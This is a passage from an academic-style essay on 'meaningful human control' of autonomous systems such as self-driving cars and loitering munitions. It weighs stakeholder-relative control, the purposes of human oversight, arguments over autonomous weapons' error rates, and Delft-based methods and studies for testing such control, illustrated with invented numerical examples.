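He thinks the last is the most plausible. Baum and colleagues try to keep the link between tracking and responsibility by appealing to roles. The research leader's reason to make time for her students is hers because she supervises them, even if everyone has some reason to value teaching. They accept that this limits their account to systems with someone in such a role.

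Veluwenkamp's solution works better for the people a system affects. It lets the cyclist's safety count without making her a controller, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone's role includes looking after her. A separate condition still requires someone to be accountable for the car.

### The case for including the people affected

With normative reasons available, the inclusion claim has an argument behind it:

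1. A system is under meaningful human control only if it can respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
2. These are normative reasons, so they can apply to the people in charge whether or not those people care about them.
3. If a system could seriously harm somebody who has not agreed to the risk, the people in charge have a moral reason to avoid that harm, and this reason is relevant wherever the harm could occur.
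4. Therefore a system that cannot respond to this reason is not under meaningful human control there.

The first premise comes from the 2018 definition and the second from Veluwenkamp. The third is a moral claim, though few people would deny it. Its wording also limits who must be included. Almost everyone has some interest in a new kind of car, since taxi drivers may lose work and residents may get quieter streets. Without a limit such as serious harm and lack of consent, the group would have no boundary and engineers could not test for it.

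"The cyclist's reasons" can mean her own reasons, such as wanting to get to work, or the reasons other people have because of her, such as the danger to her life. The argument supports only the second meaning. If it is right, the car must respond to the danger she is in, but it doesn't follow that she should have a say in the car's software.

Abbink and colleagues say that meaningful human control combines a moral ideal of individual control and responsibility with a political ideal of social control over the development of technology. The case for giving cyclists a vote rests on the political ideal, so they could make it even if every car already avoided them perfectly. Consulting cyclists is useful in any case, because they may know of dangers that engineers have missed, but it doesn't ensure that a company will sell a car that responds to them.

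### The commander who knows

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war. A commander who knows this uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage, and the attack succeeds. They hold that the weapon meets both of their conditions. It fails to respond to important moral reasons, but it does respond to her reasons, wrong as they are, and to the features of the battlefield she wants it to respond to. She also understands the weapon and is clearly to blame.

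The relative-to-stakeholders view makes this verdict less strange. If the weapon cannot tell civilians from soldiers, it is under control relative to the commander, for the sake of military advantage, but not relative to the civilians. Saying only that the weapon "is under meaningful human control" leaves out the fact that matters most to the civilians.

On the inclusion claim, the weapon isn't under meaningful human control at all. Veluwenkamp's reading seems to lead to the same result, because the commander had a strong normative reason to spare the civilians and the weapon couldn't respond to it. This is awkward, since meaningful human control is supposed to keep somebody responsible, and she obviously is. But a person can be responsible for an outcome they no longer controlled when it happened, as the drunk driver was. The commander's responsibility could likewise come from her decision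 to launch.

How much control she had over what happened to the villagers largely depends on what else she knew. If she knew that they were in the target area and would be hit, her decision to launch determined what happened to them, and she could have spared them by not launching. In that case, the 2018 verdict seems right. If she knew only that the weapon couldn't distinguish a villager from a soldier, she took a terrible risk, but nobody controlled which people it killed. She is to blame in both cases, but she had little control over what happened to the villagers in the second.

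A rule that required only control relative to *somebody* would therefore permit her weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can accept this because they never claimed that meaningful human control makes a system's behaviour morally appropriate, and they regard the attack as unlawful anyway. But anyone who expects a requirement of meaningful human control to protect civilians by itself also needs the inclusion claim.

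### One car, three scores

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of group matters. Engineers put the self-driving car through 200 encounters with cyclists. Before the test, they write down what the reasons of three groups call for in each encounter:

- The owner wants to arrive on time.
- The traffic authority wants drivers to obey the rules, including a minimum distance when they pass a bicycle.
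- Cyclists need the car to stay back whenever passing would be dangerous, even if it would be legal, as it might be beside a wobbling child.

The car scores a point with a group if it does what that group's reasons call for and would not have done so without those reasons. A car that drives slowly everywhere would therefore score no points with cyclists just for being slow. *CARE-Drive* (2026) proposes a real test based on a similar principle. It examines whether a driving model's decisions respond systematically to explicit human reasons, and it doesn't require access to the model's internal workings.

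Let the threshold be 85 per cent, or 170 encounters out of 200. The engineers test the original software and two more careful versions.

| | Original | Wider passes | Most cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 192 (96%) | 172 (86%) | 160 (80%) |
| Traffic authority | 188 (94%) | 188 (94%) | 188 (94%) |
| Cyclists | 142 (71%) | 186 (93%) | 196 (98%) |
| Average | 87% | 91% | 91% |

The original car passes relative to its owner and the traffic authority but fails relative to cyclists. On the relative-to-stakeholders view, there is no further verdict to give. On the inclusion claim, the car is not under meaningful human control on these roads, because it fails relative to cyclists, the people it could seriously harm. The average of 87 per cent would hide this failure.

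The traffic authority's score also shows a weakness in using norms to represent other people. The original car follows the rules in 94 per cent of encounters, but it endangers cyclists in many of them because a legal pass can still be too close. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mention moral norms as well as legal ones, so they could reply that the car should follow an unwritten rule to wait. Engineers would then need to find out what that rule requires, probably by asking cyclists.

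So far the owner's score has measured what he wants. Suppose that in 50 of the 58 encounters where the original car failed cyclists, it squeezed past as he wished, although he ought to have waited. If we count his normative reasons instead, his score falls from 192 to 142 (71 per cent), and the car is not under meaningful human control relative to its own owner. Much of the inclusion claim therefore follows once we count the owner's duties to other people among his reasons.

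The single threshold is a simplification, because a failure that delays the car's owner by a minute is much less serious than one that may kill a cyclist. Under the 2018 account, the required level of responsiveness can vary with the context, so people might reasonably demand 80 per cent for the owner and 99 per cent for cyclists. Even the most cautious version would then fall short by one percentage point.

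### What if the groups disagree?

In some encounters, nothing the car could do would satisfy both the owner and the cyclist. It can then score with at most one of them. If there are *k* such encounters, the two scores cannot add up to more than 400 − *k*. Each group needs 170 points, so both can pass only if

340 ≤ 400 − *k*, or *k* ≤ 60.

If the owner and the cyclist conflict in more than 60 of the 200 encounters, no software can be under meaningful human control relative to both. This result would be useful to a city even though the requirement can't be met, because the city could build a cycle lane, accept a lower threshold for owners, or keep the cars off that road.

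Many conflicts also disappear if we count only normative reasons, because an owner's wish to save a minute doesn't justify endangering somebody. Other conflicts remain. For example, a car might be able to protect either its passenger or a cyclist but not both, and both have a strong claim to safety. The relation shows who would lose from each choice, but choosing between them requires a further moral judgement. Baum and colleagues expect careful people to set different priorities for similar systems, and conclude that others must be able to challenge those priorities.

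Another objection is that the relative-to-stakeholders view makes the concept empty. If we may choose any group, almost every machine, including a bank robber's getaway car, will be under control relative to someone. An army could choose its own commanders as the group and claim that all its weapons are under meaningful human control.

The army's statement might even be true, just as an act can be legal in one country and illegal in another. Once we have named the group, the reasons, the context and the threshold, testers can find out whether the system responds as required, whatever the army thinks. But which group a rule *ought* to name is a moral question, as the 2018 paper admits. The inclusion claim answers part of that question by requiring the army to include the villagers.

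The inclusion claim doesn't require a weapon to spare everyone it might kill, which would rule out meaningful human control of any lethal weapon. The munition affects nobody more than the enemy radar crew, but the moral reason to avoid harming them can be outweighed, and most theories of just war allow soldiers to attack enemy soldiers. Once the crew has surrendered, that reason is no longer outweighed. A munition that detects only radar signals would dive at them anyway, so it doesn't satisfy the inclusion claim even with respect to the enemy.

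The most serious objection is that if a system must respond to everyone's moral reasons, "under meaningful human control" may just mean "behaves well", which we already have words for. The 2018 paper avoids this by allowing a controlled system to pursue bad goals. Giving that up would lose something important, because a tyrant who directs a precise weapon at his opponents is in control of it, and we blame him for that reason.

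The inclusion claim can keep this distinction between control and goodness if it requires only that the system be *able* to respond to the relevant reasons. Control then depends on what people could make the system do, whether or not what they actually make it do is good. Guidance control works the same way, since people who knowingly do wrong can recognise the reasons against it and could have acted on them. Suppose the tyrant's weapon can reliably distinguish civilians from soldiers and would spare civilians if he ordered it to, but he orders it to kill them. The weapon and its user together could have responded to the reason to spare them, and failed to do so because he chose otherwise. He has meaningful human control over the weapon even though he uses it to commit murder. If instead the weapon cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, he can spare civilians only by not using it near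 them, and no one can save them by changing their mind after he launches it.

A drawback of this reply is that a precise weapon in a tyrant's hands scores better for control than a crude one in the hands of someone careful, even though it may be more dangerous to civilians. The inclusion claim protects people from machines that cannot take account of them, but not from a controller who chooses to ignore them.

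### Whose goals, and at what level

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, also make control relative, but they start from goals instead of moral reasons. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen whatever we do. They distinguish the *entity* that sets a goal, which may be a person, a company or a research community, from the *system* it uses to achieve the goal. The entity must be able to set and reset its goals. The system must sense, decide and intervene in a working loop, have enough capacity to handle disturbances, and have parts whose goals are sufficiently aligned.

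Chin and colleagues say that we must always ask who is in control and at what level. In the same situation, one group may be in control while another has lost it. A person can also lose control of a minor goal but keep control of a more important one. If automated cars make the main road too dangerous, a cyclist can no longer choose that road but may still get to work by another. These levels resemble the scale of near and distant reasons, since lower-level goals serve higher-level ones.

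Their concept only partly resembles meaningful human control. Their definition doesn't require anyone to be morally responsible, and an AI system counts as an entity if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed. The knowing commander is in control on their account because she sets a goal and achieves it. Here their concept is closer to effective control, although they extend it well beyond the control of machines.

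However, it gives the people affected a different role. On the inclusion claim, the cyclist's life gives other people a reason to restrain the car. For Chin and colleagues, she can herself be a controller of her own goals, though not of the car, and the car may deprive her of that control without anyone else gaining it. Suppose the passing cars frighten her so much that she gives up cycling. None of them has hit her, and the engineers' 200 encounters will not include her because she is no longer on the road. If the most nervous cyclists stop first, the car's score with the rest may even go up.

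## Why human control matters, and what it may cost

How much human control a system needs, and who should have it, depends on what the control is for. Consider a cyclist who gives up cycling to avoid self-driving cars. She is now safe from them, so the engineers have succeeded if human control is meant only to prevent injuries, but they have failed if it is meant to give people some say over the machines around them.

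Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that even supporters of meaningful human control haven't settled what it should consist of. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) finds the concept still vague and contested in law, and cites the philosophers Jovana Davidovic and Scott Robbins, among others. Davidovic asks what purpose the control serves, and Robbins asks who would have it and over what.

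### Five purposes

Davidovic (2023) complains that most discussions cover who should exercise control and when, but never why. She distinguishes five purposes of human control and argues that each calls for a different arrangement.

The first reason for human control is safety. A human might notice that a man the software classed as a combatant is carrying a carpet, not a rocket launcher. If safety is the aim, only evidence can show whether a human should make the final decision, oversee the system generally, or just decide whether to deploy it.

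When the purpose of human control is to make someone responsible, there is more freedom in choosing who has it. Davidovic thinks an organisation could follow its existing chain of responsibility, or even assign control arbitrarily, as long as the assignment is clear. That may be enough for strict liability, but not for moral blame. Davidovic accepts that moral and legal responsibility may need different arrangements, and that the responsible person needs enough explanation to form a justified belief about the system. She also separates responsibility from accountability, which sometimes requires only an explanation of why a system decided one way and not another, and software can occasionally provide that.

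If the purpose is to protect dignity, most accounts require a human to be the last link before a death. Democratic consent requires that the people subject to a system understand it well enough to accept, refuse or challenge it. For example, a prisoner may want to contest a parole algorithm's score even if the algorithm is accurate. An institution may also want only the appearance of control, to keep the public's trust. A backup driver might reassure pedestrians without making a driverless car any safer. Davidovic leaves open whether this is a good reason for human control, and it could be dangerous if a pedestrian steps into the road because they trust a driver who can't help them.

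For the loitering munition, the five purposes point to different people:

| Purpose | Who needs control |
|---|---|
| Safety | Whoever makes wrongful strikes rarest, which may mean nobody after launch |
| Responsibility | A commander who understands the munition and knows they must answer for it |
| Dignity | An operator who decides on each dive |
| Democratic consent | Citizens, and ideally the villagers, with enough information to object |
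| Public trust | An operator whom people can see, whatever that operator can do |

The 2018 account mainly serves responsibility, although its tracking condition also helps with safety.

### Operators, designers and the choice to delegate

Robbins (2023) takes the phrase "meaningful human control" apart word by word and finds that writers place the control in very different things.

Many people take human control to mean that an operator makes the decision, but the operator may have nothing to base it on. The architect Eyal Weizman lost his permission to travel to the United States without a visa because an algorithm had flagged him as a security threat. The analyst handling his case didn't know why, and said that finding out would require fifteen years of Weizman's detailed travel history.

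Others mean control over the design, including the data a system learns from. Robbins describes an algorithm that detected skin cancer about as well as dermatologists but performed very poorly on darker skin. Of the 2,436 training images for which skin colour was available, only 10 showed darker skin. The designers could have corrected this imbalance, and a doctor who knows about it can at least give the result less weight.

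A third kind of control is choosing what to delegate. Robbins would not let machines make value judgements when people can't inspect the grounds for them. He also points out that nobody can check some of these judgements afterwards. If a court keeps a prisoner locked up because a system labels him high-risk, nobody will find out whether he would have offended if released.

Robbins also considers the control lost by people who encounter autonomous systems. When he cycles, he looks drivers in the eye to find out whether they have seen him, and changes course if they haven't. He can't find out whether a self-driving car has detected him by looking at its passenger. A light on the car that confirmed it had detected a cyclist would restore some of the cyclist's control, though only over what she did next, not over the car.

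Robbins doesn't say which of these meanings is right, and the purposes Davidovic identifies for human control help explain why there may be no single answer. Dignity seems to require an operator to decide, safety often depends more on design, and citizens can most easily have a say in what to delegate.

### The argument from fewer errors

An army might find that its munition makes fewer grave mistakes alone than when an operator has to confirm each dive. The case against requiring that operator is then simple:

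1. In some missions, an autonomous weapon would wrongly kill fewer people by itself than under human supervision.
2. An army that has to supervise the weapon in those missions will therefore wrongly kill more people.
3. Nothing else that supervision achieves is worth those extra deaths.
4. So it is wrong to require supervision in those missions.

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, provides much of the support for the first premise. He argues that critics compare the machine with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. In one study he cites, trained naval officers judged the threat from incoming aircraft in simulated scenarios. They ignored how common real threats were and gave more weight to evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers were as prone to this as trainees.

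Heller thinks supervising a machine adds further problems, because people may trust it too much or too little. As an example of too little trust, he cites the crew of the USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner after ignoring information from their own combat system that the plane was climbing. He expects these problems to get worse as weapons become faster and operate in swarms.

The people who program and activate weapons are human too, but Heller replies that they decide before the battle, when they have time to think. He would therefore replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". Before an attack, people would choose a lawful target or class of targets and make sure that the weapon could complete the mission at least as well as human soldiers. This differs less from the 2018 account than it sounds, because that account already allows control from a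 distance. Heller's argument is a much stronger objection to live supervision than to control in the 2018 account's sense.

In a later reply to critics, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) insists that autonomous weapons must be compared with human soldiers case by case, and that the state must prove its weapon complies with the law of war at least as well as soldiers would. He thinks weapons could meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in a dense city.

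However, a munition that outperforms human soldiers might still do better with an operator supervising it. Ronald Arkin's point that human combatants commit war crimes with frightening frequency leaves the same possibility open. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls this point the most compelling case for moral gains from autonomy. Heller's evidence shows that supervisors are unreliable, but a supervisor who wrongly trusts the munition nine times out of ten still prevents the tenth mistake. The first premise requires that supervisors also *cause* errors, and that these outweigh the ones they prevent.

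Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, doubt the figures cited in favour of machines. They trace Heller's figure of nearly 95 per cent accuracy for a weapon-detection product to a promotional video for a system meant for places like shopping malls and hotels. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* denies that we can compare machine and human reliability directly, because reliability depends on both the user and the setting. These are good reasons to demand better evidence, but they don't show that the first premise is false everywhere. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany, 2025) takes no side in what it calls an ongoing debate. ICRAC, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, concedes in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* that the law can't reasonably demand perfection of machines, since humans are incapable of it.

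### What could be worth the extra deaths?

The third premise is moral, so better tests won't settle it. One reply is that if nobody is responsible for the munition's mistakes, nobody may bother to correct them, and a weapon that is safer this year may not be safer in ten years. This is a reasonable worry, but it is about safety. Another reply is that victims' families are owed somebody who will answer for what happened, even if this prevents no further deaths. They are owed that, but it is hard to tell a family to accept a higher risk of being killed so that somebody can be held responsible.

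An army can usually keep someone responsible for a munition's attacks without having a person confirm each one. A commander can meet the tracing condition by understanding how the munition can fail and accepting responsibility before launch. The need for responsibility therefore supports some kind of human control, but not necessarily supervision of every attack.

The reply from dignity does require a late human decision. Heyns (2017) holds that the rights to life and dignity rule out fully autonomous weapons, even if they clearly surpassed human targeting and could save many lives. In earlier work that Heller quotes, Heyns wrote that a human should "decide afresh" each time whether to use force, because a machine can't do justice to the gravity of the decision.

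Heller answers that the person who programs or activates the weapon makes the decision. He adds that the people a bomber crew kills from 25,000 feet are just as faceless to the crew. A Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range. Soldiers often fire at a suspected position without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic reply that such soldiers still understand what it means to kill a person. Like O'Connell, they doubt that programming a weapon beforehand can replace a decision in the moment.

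Sharkey (2018) agrees with Heller that other weapons compromise dignity too, and advises critics of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone. Kahn's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* lists the concept of dignity itself as the first of several obstacles to a ban based on it. But if a high-altitude bomber also compromises dignity, that may be a reason to object to both weapons.

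The argument from fewer errors concerns only wrongful deaths, whereas the dignity objection also covers lawful ones. According to this objection, even an enemy radar crew should not die without a human having considered their deaths. The objection is much less convincing when applied to the villagers. If more of them die because an operator is required, the army has hardly shown respect for the additional victims. Even Robert Sparrow, who has called autonomous weapons evil in themselves, grants that fewer noncombatant deaths would make a strong case for using them.

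### When errors come together

Critics can also accept that the machine makes fewer errors on average but object to how those errors are distributed. Schwarz and Renic warn that targeting systems are brittle: slightly unfamiliar data can cause them to make errors. If an army installs the same software in every munition, all of them may fail at once.

In an example with invented numbers, an army launches 100 munitions on the same day. Under supervision, each has a 3 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target, independently of the others. Without supervision, all 100 attack the right targets on 98 per cent of days. On the other 2 per cent, something the engineers never considered, such as a new kind of civilian radar, makes all 100 attack the wrong targets. The average is three wrongful attacks a day with supervision and two without.

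So the unsupervised munitions do better on average, but they have a one-in-fifty chance each day of making 100 wrongful attacks. With supervision, the chance of even 20 in a day is less than one in a billion. The machine's average is also harder to measure. If engineers tried the munitions on 50 separate days, the chance that they would never meet the bad condition is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

More than a third of such trials would therefore record no errors at all, even after 5,000 perfect attacks.

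This matters to anyone who thinks a massacre is worse than the same number of scattered deaths, or who doubts that the army knows the true average, but it doesn't refute somebody who cares only about that average. Human errors aren't fully independent either, since operators share training, orders and bad intelligence. An operator who approves whatever the software suggests will fail whenever it does. Schwarz and Renic describe a targeting process that may require people to authorise as many as 80 targets in an hour. At that rate, a better protection might be to launch fewer munitions at once and give somebody the power to halt the rest after the first wrongful strike.

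### One review, two kinds of error

Human review can prevent one kind of error and cause another. Suppose the munition detects 1,000 enemy radars over a campaign. It should hold back from the 100 that have civilians nearby and destroy the other 900. The army compares three arrangements: the munition acts alone, an operator confirms every dive, or an operator confirms only the dives for which the software's confidence is low.

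The operator spots civilians the software has missed. But some confirmations come too late, and an operator who mistrusts the software cancels lawful dives. Suppose each wrongful strike kills five civilians, and one in five of the missed radars later helps the enemy shoot down an aircraft with one pilot on board.

| | Munition alone | Every dive confirmed | Uncertain dives confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
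| Wrongful strikes | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Radars wrongly spared | 20 | 140 | 40 |
| Correct decisions | 97.2% | 85.6% | 95.5% |
| Civilians killed | 40 | 20 | 25 |
| Pilots killed | 4 | 28 | 8 |
| Total deaths | 44 | 48 | 33 |

If the army could choose only between the first two arrangements, the munition alone would be more accurate and cause fewer deaths, while confirming every dive would halve the number of civilians killed. Even the purpose of safety gives no verdict until somebody decides how to weigh these deaths. Let a civilian's death count *w* times as much as a pilot's. Confirming every dive is then better if

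20*w* + 28 < 40*w* + 4, or *w* > 1.2.

Somebody who gives civilians only slightly more weight than pilots should therefore want the operator, and somebody who counts them equally should not.

The third arrangement has the fewest deaths overall. Confirming every dive is better than the third arrangement only if *w* is greater than 4. But the third arrangement would not satisfy Heyns, because the munition still kills people without a late human decision whenever the software's confidence is high. For him, only the middle column is acceptable, whatever *w* is.

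If the purpose is responsibility, the table isn't enough to choose among the three. A commander who has studied and accepted these figures could answer for any of the three, but an operator who gets two seconds and a blurred picture could not, even if they confirmed every dive. The table also doesn't show consent, which would require the army to publish the figures and let pilots, citizens and perhaps the villagers object to the value of *w* that somebody has chosen for them.

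### Control for its own sake

The commander presumably wanted the munition because it gave him more control over what he hit than an artillery barrage would. Yet people worry that he has less control with such weapons. *The Control Paradox* (Di Nucci, 2020) is named after this pattern: we often introduce technology to improve our control over a task, and then fear that it will take control away from us. Di Nucci finds something similar in politics, where voters delegate power to representatives and may end up feeling powerless. He thinks a better understanding of delegation could help.

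The commander has more control over the kind of object the munition hits and less over when it dives, which resolves much of the paradox. This may be an excellent trade if he cares only about results, but it will still trouble him if he thinks deciding on each death is valuable in itself.

Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, takes up this second kind of value. He notes that more control isn't always better, though writers who worry about losing control of AI, such as Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, seem to assume it is. In ordinary life, we admire self-control, perhaps for its own sake, but control over other people is often wrong. He suggests that controlling an AI system could be good in itself, as well as useful, if it is a form of self-control, but that complete control could be wrong if the system were a person. His "new control problem" is to distinguish the cases where complete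 control is clearly good from those where something is wrong with wanting it.

The suggestion about self-control fits the 2018 account well, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which a person acts. A commander whose munition doesn't respond to his reasons is then a little like somebody whose hand moves against their will. But the munition also gives him power over the people in the valley, and Nyholm finds this kind of control problematic. More control for the commander may be good as self-control and bad as power over them, so the case for giving it to him can't rest only on its value in itself.

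One way to test whether somebody values human control for its own sake is to offer them two arrangements with the same results, only one of which has a human deciding on each dive. If they prefer that one, we can then ask how much worse its results would have to be before they changed their mind. In the invented campaign, having a human confirm every dive instead of only the uncertain ones saves five civilians but loses twenty pilots. Anyone who cares about results has to weigh those losses against each other, and anyone who also values the human decision itself has to say how many of the pilots' lives they would give up for it.

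## Testing for meaningful human control

Anyone willing to give something up for human control needs a way to find out whether a particular system is under it. Engineers can measure a car's braking distance, but the tracking and tracing conditions don't specify what to measure. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have done much of the work to make these conditions testable.

### Four properties

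*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposed four properties that a system needs to be under meaningful human control. The group, which included Van den Hoven and Veluwenkamp, reached these properties by brainstorming from the two conditions, not by experiment.

The system must have an explicit *moral operational design domain* and stay inside it. Carmakers already define an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and traffic in which the automation is designed to work. That covers what a car can do, and the moral version adds what it ought to do. The self-driving car may be able to squeeze past a cyclist on a narrow village street, but its moral domain could forbid this or exclude the street altogether. An inspector would check that the limits are written down and that the car obeys them. A boundary on the car's map could keep it off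 the street. Other moral limits are harder to enforce because people disagree about them and can't always express them in numbers, so an inspector may find that the car enforces only the easy ones.

People and machine also need compatible representations of the task, their surroundings and each other's limits. The most dangerous mismatch is about who is driving, since the owner may think the car is in charge while the car's software treats the owner as in charge. Designers must also decide how much the car needs to represent about other people. A pedestrian's position and direction may be enough, or the car may also need their height, age and intentions. To check that the representations are compatible, a tester could pause a simulated drive, ask the owner what the car has detected and will do next, and compare the answers with the car's records.

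Another property concerns the people who are supposed to be in control. Their responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

These quantities have no common unit, so nobody can calculate whether the inequality holds, but an inspector can use it to decide what to compare. In Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' example, the driver may take over at any time and must always stay alert. However, the car doesn't check that the driver is alert, and the manufacturer advertises how much the car can do by itself. The driver has full authority, but their ability shrinks as their attention and skill fade, and so does the responsibility they can fairly bear.

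Finally, there must be explicit links between what the machine does and people who are aware of their responsibility. There is a *forward link* if the engineer who decides how closely the car may pass a bicycle knows at the time that they will have to answer for that decision. There is a *backward link* if investigators can work back from a crash to the decision and the person who made it, so the manufacturer must keep records. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this requirement may be stricter than the 2018 tracing condition. On their view, tracing fails if nobody can readily identify the link, even if everyone involved decided responsibly.

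They hold that a system that completely lacks one of these properties is not under meaningful human control, but that having all four does not guarantee such control. An inspector can therefore use the list to fail a car but not to pass it. Each property comes in degrees, and they think people must judge case by case how much is enough.

### Finding everyone who has influence

An inspector also has to know which people to assess for ability and responsibility, and *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) offers a way to find out. Calvert reviewed work on weapons, driving and healthcare, consulted six experts on related concepts, and derived nine principles. Some restate tracking and tracing. Others require engineers to involve a broad range of stakeholders, make clear how person and machine share control, and build in redundancy, a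 safeguard that Calvert says the theory had lacked.

The framework built on these principles is a map with the machine and its user at the centre and any remote supervisor at the edge of this central group. Designers and trainers are further out, followed by regulators and then society as a whole. Engineers ask how each person or group can influence the machine and whether that person or group knows enough to do so.

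The map also shows how control changes over time. In *proximal updating*, the user or the machine learns from experience. In *distal updating*, someone further away deliberately changes the system, for example by sending new software or retraining drivers. Either can reduce control, though Calvert presents both as ways to improve it. The owner can learn from experience to pay less attention, and a software update may make the car safer while leaving the owner with outdated beliefs about what it can do. A test result should therefore expire when the software changes, and perhaps after a fixed period even when it doesn't.

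Calvert's framework has no score or pass mark, and Calvert concedes that it captures tracking less easily than tracing. The cyclist appears on the map as an "external agent" in the car's surroundings. She can affect what the car does next, but she can change how engineers design it only through feedback that reaches manufacturers, regulators or the public.

### What Tesla drivers said

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, asked whether drivers feel safer when a car tracks their reasons. They reused interviews with 103 people who were trying a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, which drivers must supervise, and analysed 99 of them. A program searched the transcripts for places where drivers mentioned a driving task, such as braking, close to words about safety or trust. The researchers then judged whether the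 car had done what the driver expected. These are the totals for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane:

| What the driver reported | Car tracked the driver's reasons | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the car | 22 | 2 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 9 |

Drivers never reported feeling unsafe when the car had tracked their reasons. But of the 50 comments about safety when the car had not tracked their reasons, 13 (26 per cent) still described feeling safe. Some felt safe because they could easily take over. One kept a foot on the accelerator almost all the time, ready to override sudden braking.

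The numbers are counts of comments rather than people. The researchers also took both the car's behavior and the drivers' feelings from the same descriptions, so the two columns are not independent of the feelings they are supposed to explain. Suryana and colleagues recommend adding data from the cars.

Some of the classifications depend on which reasons count. One driver felt safe although the car moved into a lane that didn't look faster but was faster ten seconds later. The researchers counted this as a failure to track the driver's reasons, but the car had gone against only his or her immediate intention and had served the longer-term plan of getting there sooner. Another driver distrusted the system because it could brake hard when it saw a pedestrian on a crossing. The researchers counted this as a failure too because they considered only drivers' reasons, though the pedestrian might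 have called it a success.

### Steering round a motorcyclist

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* compared drivers' feelings with measurements of what they did. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36, from the student and research community at Delft, drove in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. The car kept to 50 km/h, and the drivers had no pedals. They had to overtake slower traffic on a two-lane road with oncoming vehicles. At some point in every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash.

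Each person drove once by hand and eight times with automation, four times in each of two modes. In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation both push on the wheel continuously. In *traded control*, the automation steers until the driver pushes hard enough, and then the driver alone steers. After each automated run, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". Five of these corresponded to the four properties, though none addressed the moral operational design domain, which was the same in both modes.

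In traded control, drivers reacted later, by 1.33 standard deviations, and took over less often, by 1.37. Both gaps are large, but part of each may come from the definitions, because the researchers had to define a reaction and a takeover differently in the two modes. The shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist, which was defined the same way in both modes, was only 0.35 standard deviations shorter in traded control.

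The researchers had also predicted 15 links between feelings and behaviour, and the data confirmed only one. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (slope −0.34, *p* = 0.001). A second link was statistically significant but ran the wrong way, because drivers who reacted more slowly felt *more* in control (slope 0.24, *p* = 0.014). With 15 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is

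1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54,

so the second result may be a fluke. The first would survive a strict correction for the number of tests, which requires *p* to be below 0.05/15, or about 0.003.

If the second result is real, asking drivers how much control they feel is a poor test of control, since those who felt most in control were the slowest to respond to the danger. The first result also raises a problem for this kind of test. The automation followed a recorded path and did not adapt to anybody, so the feeling of being understood came from how gently the wheel pushed. A manufacturer could raise the score for feeling understood by tuning the wheel, without making the car any more responsive to the driver's reasons.

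Drivers felt quite responsible in both modes, apparently because the researchers had told them that the system might fail and that they must intervene. Feeling responsible is part of the forward link, but it doesn't show that a driver could have done what they felt responsible for.

The study had few participants, all young and from one university, so the paper presents it mainly as a trial of a method. The paper also notes that the study covered only drivers.

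### A robot that hands over moral decisions

The driving study's approach comes from research on firefighting robots. The study describes that research as an evaluation in a computer game, but *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) reports a discussion among five experts about how to run such an evaluation. The experts, who had all published on meaningful human control, met online for about an hour and a half and responded to six deliberately provocative statements.

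The imagined robot explores a burning building and makes ordinary decisions by itself. When it classifies a decision as morally sensitive, for example whether to risk firefighters' lives to reach a victim, it passes the decision to a human operator. The operator can also take back any decision the robot has kept. If the robot wrongly keeps a morally sensitive decision, the operator scores a *hit* by taking it back and a *miss* by leaving it. Taking back a decision that was not morally sensitive is a *false alarm*. The hit rate is

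hits / (hits + misses).

A test of meaningful control needs to measure both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, although two of the experts thought the hit rate mattered and false alarms didn't matter much. An operator who took back every decision by reflex would have a perfect hit rate without exercising any judgement, much like the person who presses a button whenever a light goes on.

The experts agreed that the reason for a miss also matters. If the operator had too much to do, all five took the miss as a sign that the operator lacked meaningful control. If the operator was unaware of the moral problem, the experts wanted to know why, because an operator with no means of noticing it should not take the blame. They also warned against judging control by a single outcome, since a person who is in control can still make a mistake.

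For tracing, the discussion centred on the *cascade approach*, an earlier method by Calvert and others. Assessors rate each person involved on a six-point scale for four things: operational control, involvement, ability to understand and interact with the machine, and ability to understand their own moral responsibility for it. The earlier ratings affect how much the later ones contribute to the final score. Suppose, for simplicity, that the final score is the lowest of the four. A car owner with ratings of 5, 5, 2 and 6 then gets 2, because understanding their responsibility doesn't make up for a poor ability to understand and interact with the car. An average would give 4.5 despite that weakness.

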